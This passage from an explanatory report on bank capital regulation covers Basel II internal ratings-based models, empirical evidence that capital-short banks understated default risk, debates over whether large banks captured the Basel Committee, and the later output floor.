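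Small American banks therefore avoided the cost of the IRB, but they did not stop their largest competitors from using it. The safeguards also delayed the IRB's effect, because each bank had to complete a trial period first. Lall wrote in October 2009 that Basel II was not yet being enforced in the United States, whereas in Europe enforcement had begun in 2007. American banks' capital requirements were still calculated under Basel I when the financial crisis began.

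### Did IRB banks take business from others?

The small banks' prediction was plausible. In the mortgage example, the IRB bank saves 0.14 million a year on every 100 million of loans, so it could charge 0.14 percentage points less interest than a standardised bank and earn the same return. Borrowers who compare prices would notice that difference.

IRB banks had a similar advantage in small-business lending, which many community banks depend on. The IRB formula uses a lower correlation for companies with annual sales below €50 million, on the assumption that their defaults depend less on the state of the economy. For companies with sales of €5 million or less and a PD of 1%, this reduces the capital requirement on a 100 million portfolio from 7.4 million to 5.8 million. A standardised bank would need 8 million for the same loans if the companies had no credit ratings, or 6 million if the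 individual loans were small enough to count as retail lending.

The difference could also encourage takeovers. A portfolio of mortgages is worth more to a bank that needs half as much capital to hold it, so an IRB bank could afford to pay more for a small competitor than another small bank could. The IRB bank would first have to show that its models suited the loans it was buying, since Basel II required the borrowers in a bank's data to be comparable with its actual borrowers.

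Lall's evidence for these effects is about what banks expected. In a 2006 survey by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, 75% of more than 300 banks believed that Basel II would benefit the banks with the most advanced risk systems at the expense of those unable to adopt them. This shows that the complaint was not confined to a few lobbyists. But the survey took place before the accord took effect, and neither it nor the impact studies measured loans, prices or market shares.

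A lower capital requirement may not have led to lower loan prices. An IRB bank could pay the freed capital out to its shareholders instead of using it to compete for borrowers. A bank that already held much more capital than the minimum, or whose leverage ratio was the tighter limit, might not have changed its lending. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the same type of loan at IRB and standardised banks before and after approval. This is difficult in Europe, because the change coincided with a crisis that hit some banks much harder than others.

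## 2007 to 2018: how the models performed

Banks had barely begun to use Basel II when the financial crisis started in the summer of 2007, though critics blamed the rules for the crisis. European banks had started using them only that year, and American banks were still under Basel I.

### Could Basel II have caused the crisis?

According to *Basel RWA and rules of thumb in risk management*, an article from the IEA, a British think tank, the IIF argued that its members' models could not be to blame because most banks had started using them only in 2008. This is a good defence of the models for loans, but it does not cover trading, where banks had used VaR models to calculate capital since the 1990s.

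Lall accepts that formal implementation came late, but argues that the accord had shaped banks' investment decisions since its publication in 2004. This is possible for assets that banks planned to keep for years. A bank that bought a senior AAA securitisation tranche in 2005 could expect to need much less capital for it after moving to the IRB approach. But the capital requirement would not fall until then, and the gaps in Basel I already gave banks reasons to take some of the same risks.

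German data allow a partial test of Lall's argument. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares corporate lending by banks that adopted the IRB approach with lending by those that did not. The two groups' lending grew at similar rates before 2007 and diverged only after the reform took effect, so German banks do not seem to have expanded their corporate lending in advance. They could still have bought mortgage securities in anticipation of the new rules. That matters more for Lall's argument, but he would need evidence of what banks bought and why.

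### Northern Rock and the American investment banks

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, received permission to use the IRB in June 2007. Because the IRB required much less capital for mortgages than Basel I did, the bank expected to have surplus capital and planned a higher dividend.

Northern Rock relied heavily on selling securitised mortgages and borrowing from financial markets, and in August 2007 investors stopped providing that funding. In September the Bank of England had to support it, and depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

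Northern Rock failed because its own lenders withdrew, a risk the IRB formula does not measure, since it covers only the risk that borrowers default. Permission to use the IRB did not cause the failure. It came only weeks before the markets closed, the transitional floors would have delayed most of the capital saving, and the bank cancelled the dividend. Yet less than three months before the bank needed a rescue, its supervisor approved its models and the bank concluded that it had too much capital.

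Large American investment banks had come under model-based rules earlier. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, created a voluntary programme that let them use their own models to calculate capital for their brokerage businesses. In return, the SEC supervised each firm's whole corporate group. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns all joined.

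Bear Stearns reported more capital than the programme required shortly before its lenders withdrew in March 2008. Lehman went bankrupt that September, and the SEC closed the programme the same month. Some critics blame the programme for letting the firms borrow too much. Others dispute this, because some of the firms had borrowed as heavily relative to their equity in the late 1990s. As with Northern Rock, the capital figures gave little warning of a loss of funding.

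### Estimates and actual defaults in Germany

Behn and colleagues tested whether banks' estimates were too low by comparing them with later defaults. They used data from 2008 to 2012 in the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the IRB approach.

Supervisors approved these banks' models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the IRB and others still under the standardised approach. It estimated a PD for both, but only the PDs of the IRB loans affected its capital requirement.

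| Average, 2008–12 | Loans under the IRB | Same banks' loans awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Borrowers that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight under the IRB formula | 49% | 59% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The PDs for IRB loans were below the actual default rate in all five years, even during the economic recovery. For loans still awaiting IRB approval, the PDs were close to the default rate in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The banks' estimates were therefore more accurate, or at least more cautious, where they did not affect capital.

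The two groups of borrowers might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks, only one of which had moved the loan to the IRB approach. A PD describes the borrower, so both banks should have arrived at similar figures. For the same company in the same year, the PD was 22–29% lower on the IRB loan. Correcting the median PD of 0.38% for this gap would raise the capital requirement for an unsecured loan of 100 million from 5.2 million to between 5.9 and 6.1 million.

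Replacing the banks' PDs with actual default rates has a much larger effect. In a rough calculation, Behn and colleagues found that the 45 banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, raising the requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by 76%. Most of this came from the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs. The banks gave them an average PD of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted within a year. Using the actual default rate raises the requirement for €100 million of loans from €1.9 million to €6.1 million.

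Sorting loans by estimated PD exaggerates the error in the lowest group, because loans whose PD the banks underestimated by chance tend to fall into it. Loans whose PD was overestimated by chance tend to fall into the highest group, but that group's default rate was still 1.2 times its average estimated PD. The banks' estimates were therefore too low overall, although the shortfall may be smaller than 76%.

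### Honest mistakes or the wish to save capital

A bank can underestimate defaults without meaning to, especially if its records come from good years. But in several datasets, the underestimates depended on how much the bank needed to save capital, which should not be true of honest mistakes.

In the German IRB loan data, banks with less capital assigned lower PDs to the same company in the same year. The underestimates were largest at banks with capital ratios below 9.9%, while banks with ratios above 16.7% overestimated defaults. Banks that depended more on income from lending also reported lower PDs. Larger IRB banks assigned somewhat higher PDs than smaller ones.

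The bias came mainly from new loans. Behn and colleagues compared IRB loans made in the year after the reform with those made in the year before. By 2010, banks had underestimated the default rate by about 1 percentage point more on the newer loans than on the older ones. The researchers found no such difference for loans on the standardised approach. Banks also did not lower the PDs of existing loans when these moved to the IRB. A supervisor could easily have noticed such a cut.

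American banks showed a similar pattern. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used regulators' data on large loans that several banks had made together. Their sample covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's PD for a loan with the median PD of all the banks that reported one for that loan.

Some banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) were consistently below the median, and others' were consistently above it. The lowest bank averaged 0.32 percentage points below the median and the highest 0.47 points above. Banks with a tier 1 capital ratio 1 percentage point lower reported PDs 0.07 points lower on average. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was about 1 percentage point. Even a smaller gap matters, because with the sample's typical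 loan terms, cutting the PD from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the risk weight from about 90% to 75%, which reduces the required capital by a sixth.

These figures show which banks were more optimistic than others, but not which were right. On average only 2.4 banks reported on each loan, so the median is a weak guide to the true risk. Banks with less capital may also be more willing to take risks. Plosser and Santos tested this by following the same banks over time, and found that a bank's PDs still tended to be lower when its capital ratio was lower. The link was stronger for loans to privately owned companies, where there is less public information to contradict a bank's estimates. They found no similar link for estimates of loss given default.

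In Germany the underestimates were largest for the safest borrowers, whereas in the United States the link with capital was strongest for the riskiest. Both papers explain their result by the shape of the IRB formula, in which the same change in PD saves more capital when the PD is low. Behn and colleagues infer that banks gain most from understating low PDs, and Plosser and Santos infer that banks must understate high PDs more to achieve the same saving. Because the formula's shape is used to explain opposite results, it provides little support for either. Part of the conflict may come from the units, because lowering a PD by a tenth means 0.5 percentage points for a PD of 5% but only 0.05 for a PD of 0.5%.

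The trading book provides separate evidence, because a bank can compare its VaR with its results every day. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016) found in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* that banks under-reported their trading risk when they had less equity. In their first draft, from 2014, they estimated that a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity led to three times as many VaR breaches in the following quarter. The summary of the later version reports "substantially more" breaches but gives no figure.

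A crisis could produce this pattern even if banks weren't under-reporting on purpose, because it reduces their equity and makes markets more volatile than the models predict. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules where the benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. They concluded that banks under-reported partly to save capital. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* also reports that under-reporting was worst when risk across the financial system was high, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

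According to *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting*, banks reported lower risk weights for their loans when they faced more risk in their trading books, especially if they were short of capital.

### Risk weights after approval

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 OECD countries that received permission to use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach between 2007 and 2010. After approval, risk-weighted assets fell on average from 51.5% of total assets to 48.6%. With the same capital, this raised the average bank's capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2%.

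This fall of nearly 6% does not by itself suggest that banks cheated. Large banks had forecast a fall of about 7% in the fifth impact study, and the Basel Committee had intended part of the fall. Banks might also have moved into safer assets, measured risk more accurately, or used bad models in good faith.

Mariathasan and Merrouche tried to tell these explanations apart. When they controlled for changes in loan types, only 148 observations remained and the average fall was no longer statistically significant, although the fall at weakly capitalised banks still was. These banks did not report more bad loans after approval, which suggests their models were no worse than others at choosing borrowers, but a weak bank may be slow to admit that a loan has gone bad. The weakly capitalised banks also increased their dividends more than stronger banks did.

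In the same study, among banks that later failed or needed a rescue, reported risk rose beforehand, as it should, at those that had not yet adopted the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. It did not rise at the banks using IRB, and it fell at the weakly capitalised ones among them.

### Did the banks know?

Behn and colleagues discuss how the winner's curse could explain the bias in new loans even if no individual bank is biased. Suppose a company's true PD is 1%, and two banks estimate it at 0.6% and 1.4%. The bank with the lower estimate needs less capital, so it can offer a cheaper loan and is more likely to win the customer. If it does, the register records a PD of 0.6%.

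But the banks charged higher interest rates on their IRB loans than on those awaiting IRB approval, although they had reported lower PDs for the IRB loans, so they seem to have known that these borrowers were riskier. The register did not include interest rates, however, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for fewer than 12,000 of almost 300,000 observations. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. A loan officer can lower a PD without falsifying any number by leaving an unfavourable impression of a company's management out of its rating.

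Plosser and Santos also found that the PDs reported by banks with less capital explained less of the interest rates on their new loans. This suggests that these banks priced loans using information that they left out of their PDs. Basel II's use test was meant to discourage this, but it let a bank use different estimates for pricing and for regulatory reporting if it could justify the difference.

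### How much of the variation was real

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared risk weights using supervisory data from more than 100 major banks. Of these, 32 also supplied risk estimates for governments, banks and companies to which several of them had lent. Average risk weights varied considerably. Up to three-quarters of the variation reflected differences in the banks' assets, and much of the rest came from differences in how banks and supervisors applied the rules.

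The remaining quarter, which came from differences in practice, could still move a reported capital ratio of 10% by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though for most banks the effect was within 1 point. A similar exercise for trading, the Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets for market risk in the trading book*, found that variation was typically greater for more complex positions.

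These comparisons support the banks' claim that risk weights contained real information. But comparing banks with one another could not reveal an error they all shared. If every bank halved its PDs, the variation between banks would look much the same.

Other evidence suggests that the models were informative. In Germany, the models that supervisors had approved were slightly better at predicting which companies would default. In a 2012 version of their paper, Mariathasan and Merrouche found that for banks under Basel II, risk-weighted capital ratios predicted failure better than the simple leverage ratio when the risk of a crisis was low, but the leverage ratio was more reliable when that risk was high.

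### The effect on lending

The German data also provide some evidence on the small banks' complaint that the IRB would take business away from them. Behn and colleagues found that banks adopting the IRB increased their corporate lending by about 9% relative to other banks. The IRB banks were much larger, so the difference might have had other causes. But within the IRB banks, lending also grew about 8% more in the portfolios that had moved to the IRB than in those that had not yet moved. Lending grew most to companies with low PDs, as the Committee had intended, but the banks also underestimated these companies' risk the most.

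After Lehman collapsed, the same IRB banks reduced their lending more than standardised banks did. Average default probabilities in Germany rose considerably, which raised capital requirements under the IRB. The sharper fall in lending fits the 2001 warning by Daníelsson and his co-authors that the accord would amplify booms and busts. It is not conclusive evidence, because the crisis may have hit large international banks harder for other reasons.

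### Why approval did not prevent low estimates

Banks short of capital were the most likely to understate their risk, and in Germany they did so with models that supervisors had examined and approved. The American evidence is less informative about approval because some of the 15 banks were still in their trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their required capital.

A model can rank borrowers correctly and still underestimate how many will default. If a bank halves every borrower's estimated probability of default, the ranking does not change but the capital requirement falls. German supervisors approved models that ranked borrowers well, and banks had to check the models against actual defaults every year, but the models continued to underestimate defaults.

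Supervisors also saw much less data at once than the researchers did. In 2008 the German banks' average PD for IRB loans was 1.5%, while 3.1% of the borrowers defaulted. Across more than 51,000 loans, the error is obvious. In a single portfolio of 200 companies, the same error would mean about six defaults instead of three, which a bank could plausibly blame on bad luck or the recession. Supervisors had to assess hundreds of models this way, and they did not see the interest rates that might have raised their suspicions.

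Mariathasan and Merrouche found that risk weights fell less after approval in countries with stronger rules on external audits, and more in countries where the supervisor had many IRB banks to oversee. These countries also differed in other ways, but the results suggest that approval worked better where someone had the time and authority to check the banks' models.

Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by building the models themselves, because banks would still adjust their behaviour to whatever the model measured. Penalties might help, and Plosser and Santos point out that Basel II specified none for a credit model that performed badly. But the trading rules had included an automatic penalty since 1996, and it was not enough to stop banks short of equity from reporting VaR figures that were too low.

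## Did the banks capture the Basel Committee?

The low risk estimates at banks short of capital are evidence of harm, but they don't show who was responsible for the rules. The Basel Committee could have made the same mistake without any lobbying. Since 2009, political scientists and economists have disagreed about how much large banks influenced the Committee and whether this amounted to capture.

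### Conditions for capture

Mattli and Woods, in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009), argue that special interests can hijack regulation most easily at the global level. In their framework, rules serve the public only if two conditions hold. The institution that writes them must be open, meaning it publishes its proposals, hears every affected group and answers to someone outside. People outside the industry must also press for better rules, which requires information about a rule's effects, money to campaign and a credible alternative.

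The Basel Committee only partly met the first condition. It published drafts and invited comments, but it negotiated in private and answered to no legislature. Outside pressure was weak too. The academic critics had no organised support, and the community banks, which did have trade associations, mainly wanted fair competition. Basel II was therefore vulnerable to capture, although regulators can resist an industry even without outside scrutiny.

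Lall added timing to this framework in 2009, arguing that whoever reaches the regulators first sets the direction of the rules. Lall (2014), in *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance*, explained why large banks tend to be first. Only a few people, mostly senior staff at the largest institutions, know global markets well enough to help write workable rules, so regulators talk to them informally and often. These insiders hear of plans early, sit on advisory panels, do feasibility studies and can make their own proposals.

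Lall gives two reasons why an early proposal survives. Regulators spend years turning it into a detailed draft, so they are reluctant to abandon it. They are also not formally accountable to the citizens the rules affect, so nobody can punish them for ignoring late objections.

The small banks' experience fits this theory, because they joined the discussions after the Committee had committed itself to internal ratings. The theory fits less well with other episodes, in which the Committee changed its published proposals on market risk, credit derivatives and highly rated securitisations after the industry objected. The Committee seems to have been willing to revise drafts for large banks but not for small ones, so being early cannot be the whole explanation.

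### What a sequence of events can prove

Several theories predict that large international banks will get the rules they want. They might succeed because they can threaten to move their business elsewhere, because they have persuaded regulators that markets work best with little interference, or because they get involved in the rule-making first. As Lall points out, a researcher cannot tell which theory is right from the result alone, so they have to examine how it came about. This method, called process tracing, reconstructs a decision from documents and interviews and compares each step with what a theory predicts.

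Process tracing is good at ruling out explanations. For example, the IIF's private talks with the Committee in 1995 cannot explain the model tests of 1994. The method can also support an explanation, such as when a participant recalls why regulators agreed to a change.

The IIF's working groups helped to draft the internal ratings-based approach, but nobody can know what the Committee would have written without the industry's lobbying. The Committee's secrecy makes the industry's influence even harder to judge, because researchers must rely on the memories of participants, who may have reasons to exaggerate it or play it down.

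### Access without influence

*Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012) is the main reply to the claim of capture. It draws on archives and interviews with people involved in writing Basel II. Young found that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the policymaking process, but that this did not always give them influence. When they did have influence, the rules sometimes became stricter.

Banks had access to the Basel Committee but did not always get what they wanted. They failed to get full portfolio models accepted and could not stop the charge for operational risk. Banks might also push for stricter rules, as American banks' complaints about their foreign rivals before Basel I suggest.

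In his 2010 thesis, Young compared lobbying campaigns aimed at the Committee with campaigns in Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. He combined process tracing with regression and with a technique that looks for combinations of conditions shared by successful campaigns. He found that a campaign needed several conditions to succeed, none of which was enough by itself. Only one combination was sufficient, and he called it highly fragile.

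This is strong evidence that banks did not control the Committee, but weaker evidence against a more limited form of capture, because an industry can lose many campaigns and still win the ones that matter most to it. Banks lost on portfolio models but gained the right to supply their own risk estimates.

### Counting successes and failures

In *Asymmetric influence in global banking regulation* (2015), Goldbach tried to measure influence by comparing the positions of nine national, transnational and international actors with the contents of Basel II. An actor scored 1 on an issue if it supported a policy that the accord included, and −1 if it promoted a policy that the accord left out or openly rejected one that the accord included.

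In one of his tallies, the three most active participants had the following results.

| Participant | Proposals accepted | Proposals rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| US regulators | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Transnational banks | 17 | 26 | 40% |

Transnational banks lost more often than they won, which supports Young's argument. But the share of proposals accepted is a poor measure of influence. It can understate a lobby's influence if the lobby asks for more than it expects to get, and overstate it if regulators already intended to do what the lobby asked. One success on the central question could also matter more to banks than many defeats on details.

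Goldbach concluded that two kinds of coalition shaped Basel II at the same time. Politicians and firms within a country defended its competitive position, while internationally active firms and regulators worked across borders for common rules. He also qualified the argument about timing, concluding that late arrivals, especially in the United States, could still succeed if they raised enough alarm at home, because the Committee needed every member to agree.

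### The leaked positions

The largest statistical study is *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, a 2022 working paper by Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues. They examined 30 issues, eight from Basel II and 22 from its successor, Basel III. For each issue, they recorded whether the regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Japan had opposed the Committee's proposal. They also included the European Union for Basel III, which gave them 172 cases in total.

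They took most of these positions from Risk.net, a trade website that appears to have received leaks from inside the Committee, and filled gaps with sources such as speeches, parliamentary papers and newspapers. They then read banks' comments on the Committee's drafts to find the position of each country's "national champions", its largest banks by assets.

| Position of the country's largest banks | Cases | Cases in which the regulator opposed the proposal |
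|---|---|---|
| Not opposed | 53 | 0 |
| Opposed, on an issue that affected large banks in different countries similarly | 83 | 8 (10%) |
| Opposed, on an issue that affected them more than foreign rivals | 36 | 28 (78%) |

Haselmann and colleagues report that a regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its national champion did, by which they mean 30 percentage points. They graded the banks' opposition as none, weak or strong, and found that each step up raised the probability of the regulator's opposition by that amount, after allowing for differences between countries and issues. The raw counts happen to give the same figure, since regulators opposed 36 (30%) of the 119 proposals that their largest banks opposed and none of the other 53. On issues that affected large banks unequally, each step raised the probability by 45 points. On the remaining issues, the effect was small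 and could have been due to chance.

Haselmann and colleagues found that smaller banks had no clear effect once they accounted for the largest banks' position. This comparison is imprecise because they inferred smaller banks' views from the comments of national associations, such as the American Bankers Association, whose members also include large banks.

Of the 30 proposals, 11 met the study's definition of "watered down". The Committee delayed two, relaxed two, and either dropped the proposal or left the existing rules unchanged in the other seven cases. All eight proposals that divided large banks from different countries were watered down, compared with three of the other 22. Three of the 11 watered-down proposals were part of Basel II.

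Some of this coding is open to dispute. Haselmann and colleagues count a delay as watering down even if the content did not change. They also classify the capital floor as a proposal the Committee did not implement, although it eventually agreed on one.

### Speeches and former bankers

Regulators and banks in the same country might agree for reasons other than lobbying. To investigate this, Haselmann and colleagues analysed about 1,400 speeches from 2009 to 2016. They used software to pick out sentences about regulation and compared the number of positive and negative words in them. Individual regulators spoke less favourably about regulation when their national champions opposed the Committee's current proposals. Their tone on other subjects, such as inflation, did not change in the same way.

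*Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, a later presentation by Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), compared speeches from before and after the Committee published a draft. On issues that divided large banks, the probability that a speech favoured regulation fell by 9–10 percentage points more in countries whose national champions opposed the draft. One German official went from supporting a floor on modelled capital to opposing it in just over a year.

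On divisive issues, the effect was larger among regulators who had worked at a large bank for more than five years. A typical rise in the champion's support made a favourable speech about 4 percentage points more likely for these regulators and 1.6 points more likely for others. Across all issues, the two groups did not clearly differ.

This could mean that former bankers favoured their old industry, or that they understood its objections better. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* does not test whether former bankers took different positions in the negotiations, and the speeches all came after Basel II. Other evidence on banking careers is mixed. *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* reports no support for the idea that "revolving doors" made American state supervisors more lenient than federal ones.

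### Limits of the leaked evidence

The Committee has never taken a formal vote, so the "voting records" in the 2022 paper are reported positions. If Haselmann and colleagues found no position for a regulator, they counted that regulator as not opposed. This could exaggerate the link between regulators' objections and those of large banks if journalists were more likely to report a regulator's objection when a large bank was also complaining.

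Koetter (2021), commenting on an earlier draft of *Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, pointed out that regulators bargain before the Committee publishes a proposal, when researchers cannot observe them. If banks had already persuaded regulators to leave something out of the proposal, the data would understate the banks' influence. He also suggested that regulators might learn from the consultation, for example that a proposal would make some banks' business unworkable.

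*Comments on "The Political Economy of Financial Regulation"* (Hoshi, 2023) similarly argues that banks and their regulators may receive the same information and independently conclude that a proposal is bad. Changes that seem to water down the proposal could then be corrections, and the need for unanimity could protect countries from rules that do not suit their banks.

Shared information alone does not easily explain the contrast in the table. If regulators were simply learning that proposals were harmful, they should often have objected to proposals that hurt large banks everywhere, but they did so in only 8 of 83 cases. However, the proposals with uneven effects may also have been the worst designed.

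The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about Basel II. Haselmann and colleagues found no case in which a large bank favoured a proposal, so their data show how regulators responded to rules that banks disliked. Large banks wanted the option of using the internal ratings-based approach, so the study cannot show how that approach got into the accord. Only 40 of its 172 cases concern Basel II. For German and American positions in those cases, it draws on Goldbach's coding, so the two studies are not fully independent.

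### Why regulators might side with large banks

National competition is the best explanation for the leaked positions. A regulator that blocks a rule that would hurt its own banks more than their rivals may be protecting domestic jobs and tax revenue as well as the banks. Haselmann and colleagues argue against one public-spirited version of this explanation, that regulators were protecting domestic financial stability. They found that regulators followed their largest banks just as closely in countries where small banks had a bigger share of the market. But market share is a weak measure of the risk to stability, since one very large bank's failure can do more damage than the failure of many small ones.

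Competition explains less about the decision to allow internal models, because large banks in several countries wanted them. A shared belief in risk models fits that decision better. Federal Reserve officials defended the models in public, and regulators who believed models measured risk better would have acted much the same without lobbying. But that belief does not explain concessions such as dropping the "w factor", the proposed charge on credit derivatives.

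Dependence on industry expertise helps explain those details. The people who knew most about credit derivatives and securitisation worked for the banks that would gain from lower requirements. These products were also too new for regulators to check the banks' claims against a long record. Dependence can also lead regulators and banks to share a belief, as in Weber's "softer" form of capture, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

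### Influence and capture

The evidence that large banks influenced Basel's rules is strong, because it includes the Committee's own statement about market-risk models and a former member's view that the industry had persuaded regulators to relax the trading-book rules too far. There is only moderate evidence that banks caused the original decision to use internal ratings, which regulators had their own reasons to favour.

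Whether the banks captured the Basel Committee depends partly on the definition of capture. Baxter, writing in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, considers capture an unsteady concept in finance because large banks have a partly public role, which makes it hard to say who is capturing whom. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak when special interests make regulation serve the public less well than it could, but the regulation still does more good than harm. They call it strong when the regulation does more harm than good, which they suspect is far less common.

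Weak capture reasonably describes parts of Basel II, especially the trading-book rules. The case for strong capture is much less firm. It would require comparing Basel II with what would have happened if Basel I had stayed in force, and banks were already exploiting Basel I's rules. The German loan data come closest to this comparison, but they do not show how much risk the same banks would have hidden or moved off their balance sheets under Basel I.

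## 2010 to 2026: banks' defence of internal models against the output floor

Large banks spent the 1990s persuading regulators to accept their internal models. After the financial crisis they had to defend those models, because the Basel Committee wanted to limit how far a model could reduce a bank's capital requirement. The Committee's main tool was the output floor, a rule that risk-weighted assets calculated with internal models may not fall below a set percentage of the amount calculated with the standardised approaches. The Committee proposed a permanent floor in December 2014, but its members did not agree on the percentage until December 2017. The United States had still not finished its version of the reforms in December 2026.

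### Why regulators wanted a limit

Basel III, which the Committee published in December 2010, raised capital requirements and added an international leverage ratio but left the IRB approach largely intact. In July 2009 the Committee had decided to keep the temporary floor from 2004, which compared a bank's capital requirement with its requirement under Basel I. By 2014 that comparison was becoming impractical, because some banks moving to the IRB approach no longer had systems that could produce a Basel I figure and some countries had never adopted Basel I.

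The Basel Committee's *Capital floors* (2014) acknowledged that "banks face incentives to use overly optimistic internal models". The Committee also wanted protection against honest errors, such as those caused by thin data or by economic changes that past records do not capture. Risk-weighted assets had fallen significantly in several countries after banks there adopted models. The Committee was also worried about credibility. Its *Basel III* (2017) says that many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the height of the crisis.

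The Committee wanted both the leverage ratio and the output floor because neither could solve all of these problems alone. The leverage ratio limits a bank's total borrowing, but a bank that meets it comfortably can still expand in whichever business its models give the lowest capital requirements. The output floor limits how much the models can reduce the bank's overall requirement, but it gives little protection where the standardised risk weight is itself too low, since 72.5% of a zero weight is still zero.

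### How the output floor works

A bank with permission to use models calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the standardised approach. It then uses the larger of two figures:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (modelled assets) and (72.5% × standardised assets)

Suppose a bank has standardised risk-weighted assets of 100 billion and its internal models produce a figure of 55 billion. The floor is 72.5 billion, so its risk-weighted assets rise by 17.5 billion, or about 32%. At the basic 8% ratio, its capital requirement rises from 4.4 billion to 5.8 billion. If the models had produced 80 billion, the floor would have had no effect. The Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* (2017) says the floor caps the capital saving from models at 27.5%.

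The floor also limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic estimates, although it does not make the estimates more accurate. The bank in the example would gain nothing by lowering its estimates further, because its requirement depends on the standardised figure. But a bank whose models give 80 billion could still save capital by bringing the figure down to 72.5 billion.

The Committee chose a single floor for the whole bank over separate floors for credit, market and operational risk. A single floor is easier to explain, but it lets a bank offset one type of risk against another. Suppose a bank's standardised figure is 90 billion for loans and 10 billion for trading. If it modelled only its trading risk, it could cut that part to 2 billion without reaching the floor. If another bank with the same figures modelled its loans at 60 billion, its total of 70 billion would already be below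 the 72.5 billion floor, so a trading model would save it no capital. *FRTB internal models in fight for survival*, an article on the trade website Risk.net, reported that the floor had led large banks to consider abandoning some of their own models.

### The proposal to withdraw models

The 2014 paper left the level of the floor open, and the Committee planned to settle it by the end of 2015. It missed that date, and on 24 March 2016 it proposed a second set of restrictions. These would stop banks using the IRB approach for some loans, including loans to other financial institutions (Basel Committee, 2016). The Committee thought nobody could estimate the risk of these loans reliably enough. So few of these borrowers default that banks have little data on which to base an estimate.

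The ban would also have covered companies in groups with more than €50 billion of assets. For other companies with annual revenue above €200 million, banks could still have estimated the probability of default (PD) but not the loss given default (LGD). Where banks could still use models, the Committee wanted minimum values for their estimates, known as input floors. Raising the minimum PD for companies from 0.03% to 0.05%, for example, would have increased the lowest possible capital requirement on an ordinary unsecured loan of 100 million from 1.2 million to 1.6 million. The Committee was also considering an output floor of between 60% and 90%, though it said it did not aim to increase overall capital requirements significantly.

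### The banks' case

The IIF (2016) replied on 3 June with an 83-page letter, accepting that banks' risk weights varied too much and that some loans were hard to model. It objected mainly to the standardised approach that would replace the models, because that approach sorted most borrowers into three or four groups and gave every unrated company the same risk weight.

The IIF argued that such a rule would penalise the safest lending. The earlier figures for a 100 million loan to an unrated company show why. The last column gives the extra capital the loan would require at a bank whose capital requirement is already set by a 72.5% floor.

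| Borrower's PD | IRB alone | Standardised approach | Bank at the output floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.6 million | 8 million | 5.8 million |
| 5% | 12 million | 8 million | 5.8 million |

At such a bank, the safe loan requires over three times as much capital as under the IRB alone, and the risky loan requires less than half as much. Because the risky loan pays more interest, the bank has a reason to prefer it. The IIF predicted that banks would hold more very safe and very risky assets and that good borrowers would go to lenders outside the regulated system. Other trade associations made the same prediction, according to Risk.net's *Banks to ramp up credit risk if Basel scraps internal models*.

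In the letter, the IIF addressed the objection that a bank could keep setting prices with its own models and ignore the regulator's figure. It wrote that some banks had tried this by letting risky loans subsidise safe ones, but the safe loans then grew faster than the risky ones and the banks' return on equity fell.

The IIF also warned that credit would become more expensive and harder to get, and the trade magazine Treasury & Risk led its report on the letter with this warning. If equity returns 15% and debt 5%, as in the earlier mortgage example, the extra 4.2 million of capital on the safe loan would cost the bank 0.42 million a year. If the bank passed this on, the borrower's interest rate would rise by 0.42 percentage points. For the whole bank in the earlier example, the extra 1.4 billion of capital would cost 140 million a year, or about 0.14 percentage points on 100 billion of loans.

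The IIF presented figures from Global Credit Data, which pools banks' loan records, as evidence that the models worked. In those figures, defaults among large companies stayed below the models' predictions even at the height of the crisis. The IIF also cited a study by the rating agency Moody's, in which a ratio of equity to risk-weighted assets predicted bank failures better than a simple leverage measure.

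### How strong the banks' arguments were

The banks' strongest argument is that the floor encourages them to replace safe loans with risky ones. This follows from how the floor works, but the effect is limited. As a bank does this, its modelled figure rises until the floor no longer applies, and further risky lending then needs the full amount of capital. The leverage ratio creates the same incentive, and regulators had already accepted that drawback.

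The evidence on defaults was weaker. An average across many banks can look cautious even if the banks short of capital understate their risk, as studies of German and American loans found they did. The German estimates were also too low on average, though they covered a wider range of companies than the IIF's figures. The IIF claimed that average risk weights had been stable since 2008, which is hard to reconcile with the Committee's observation that they fell in several countries after banks adopted models.

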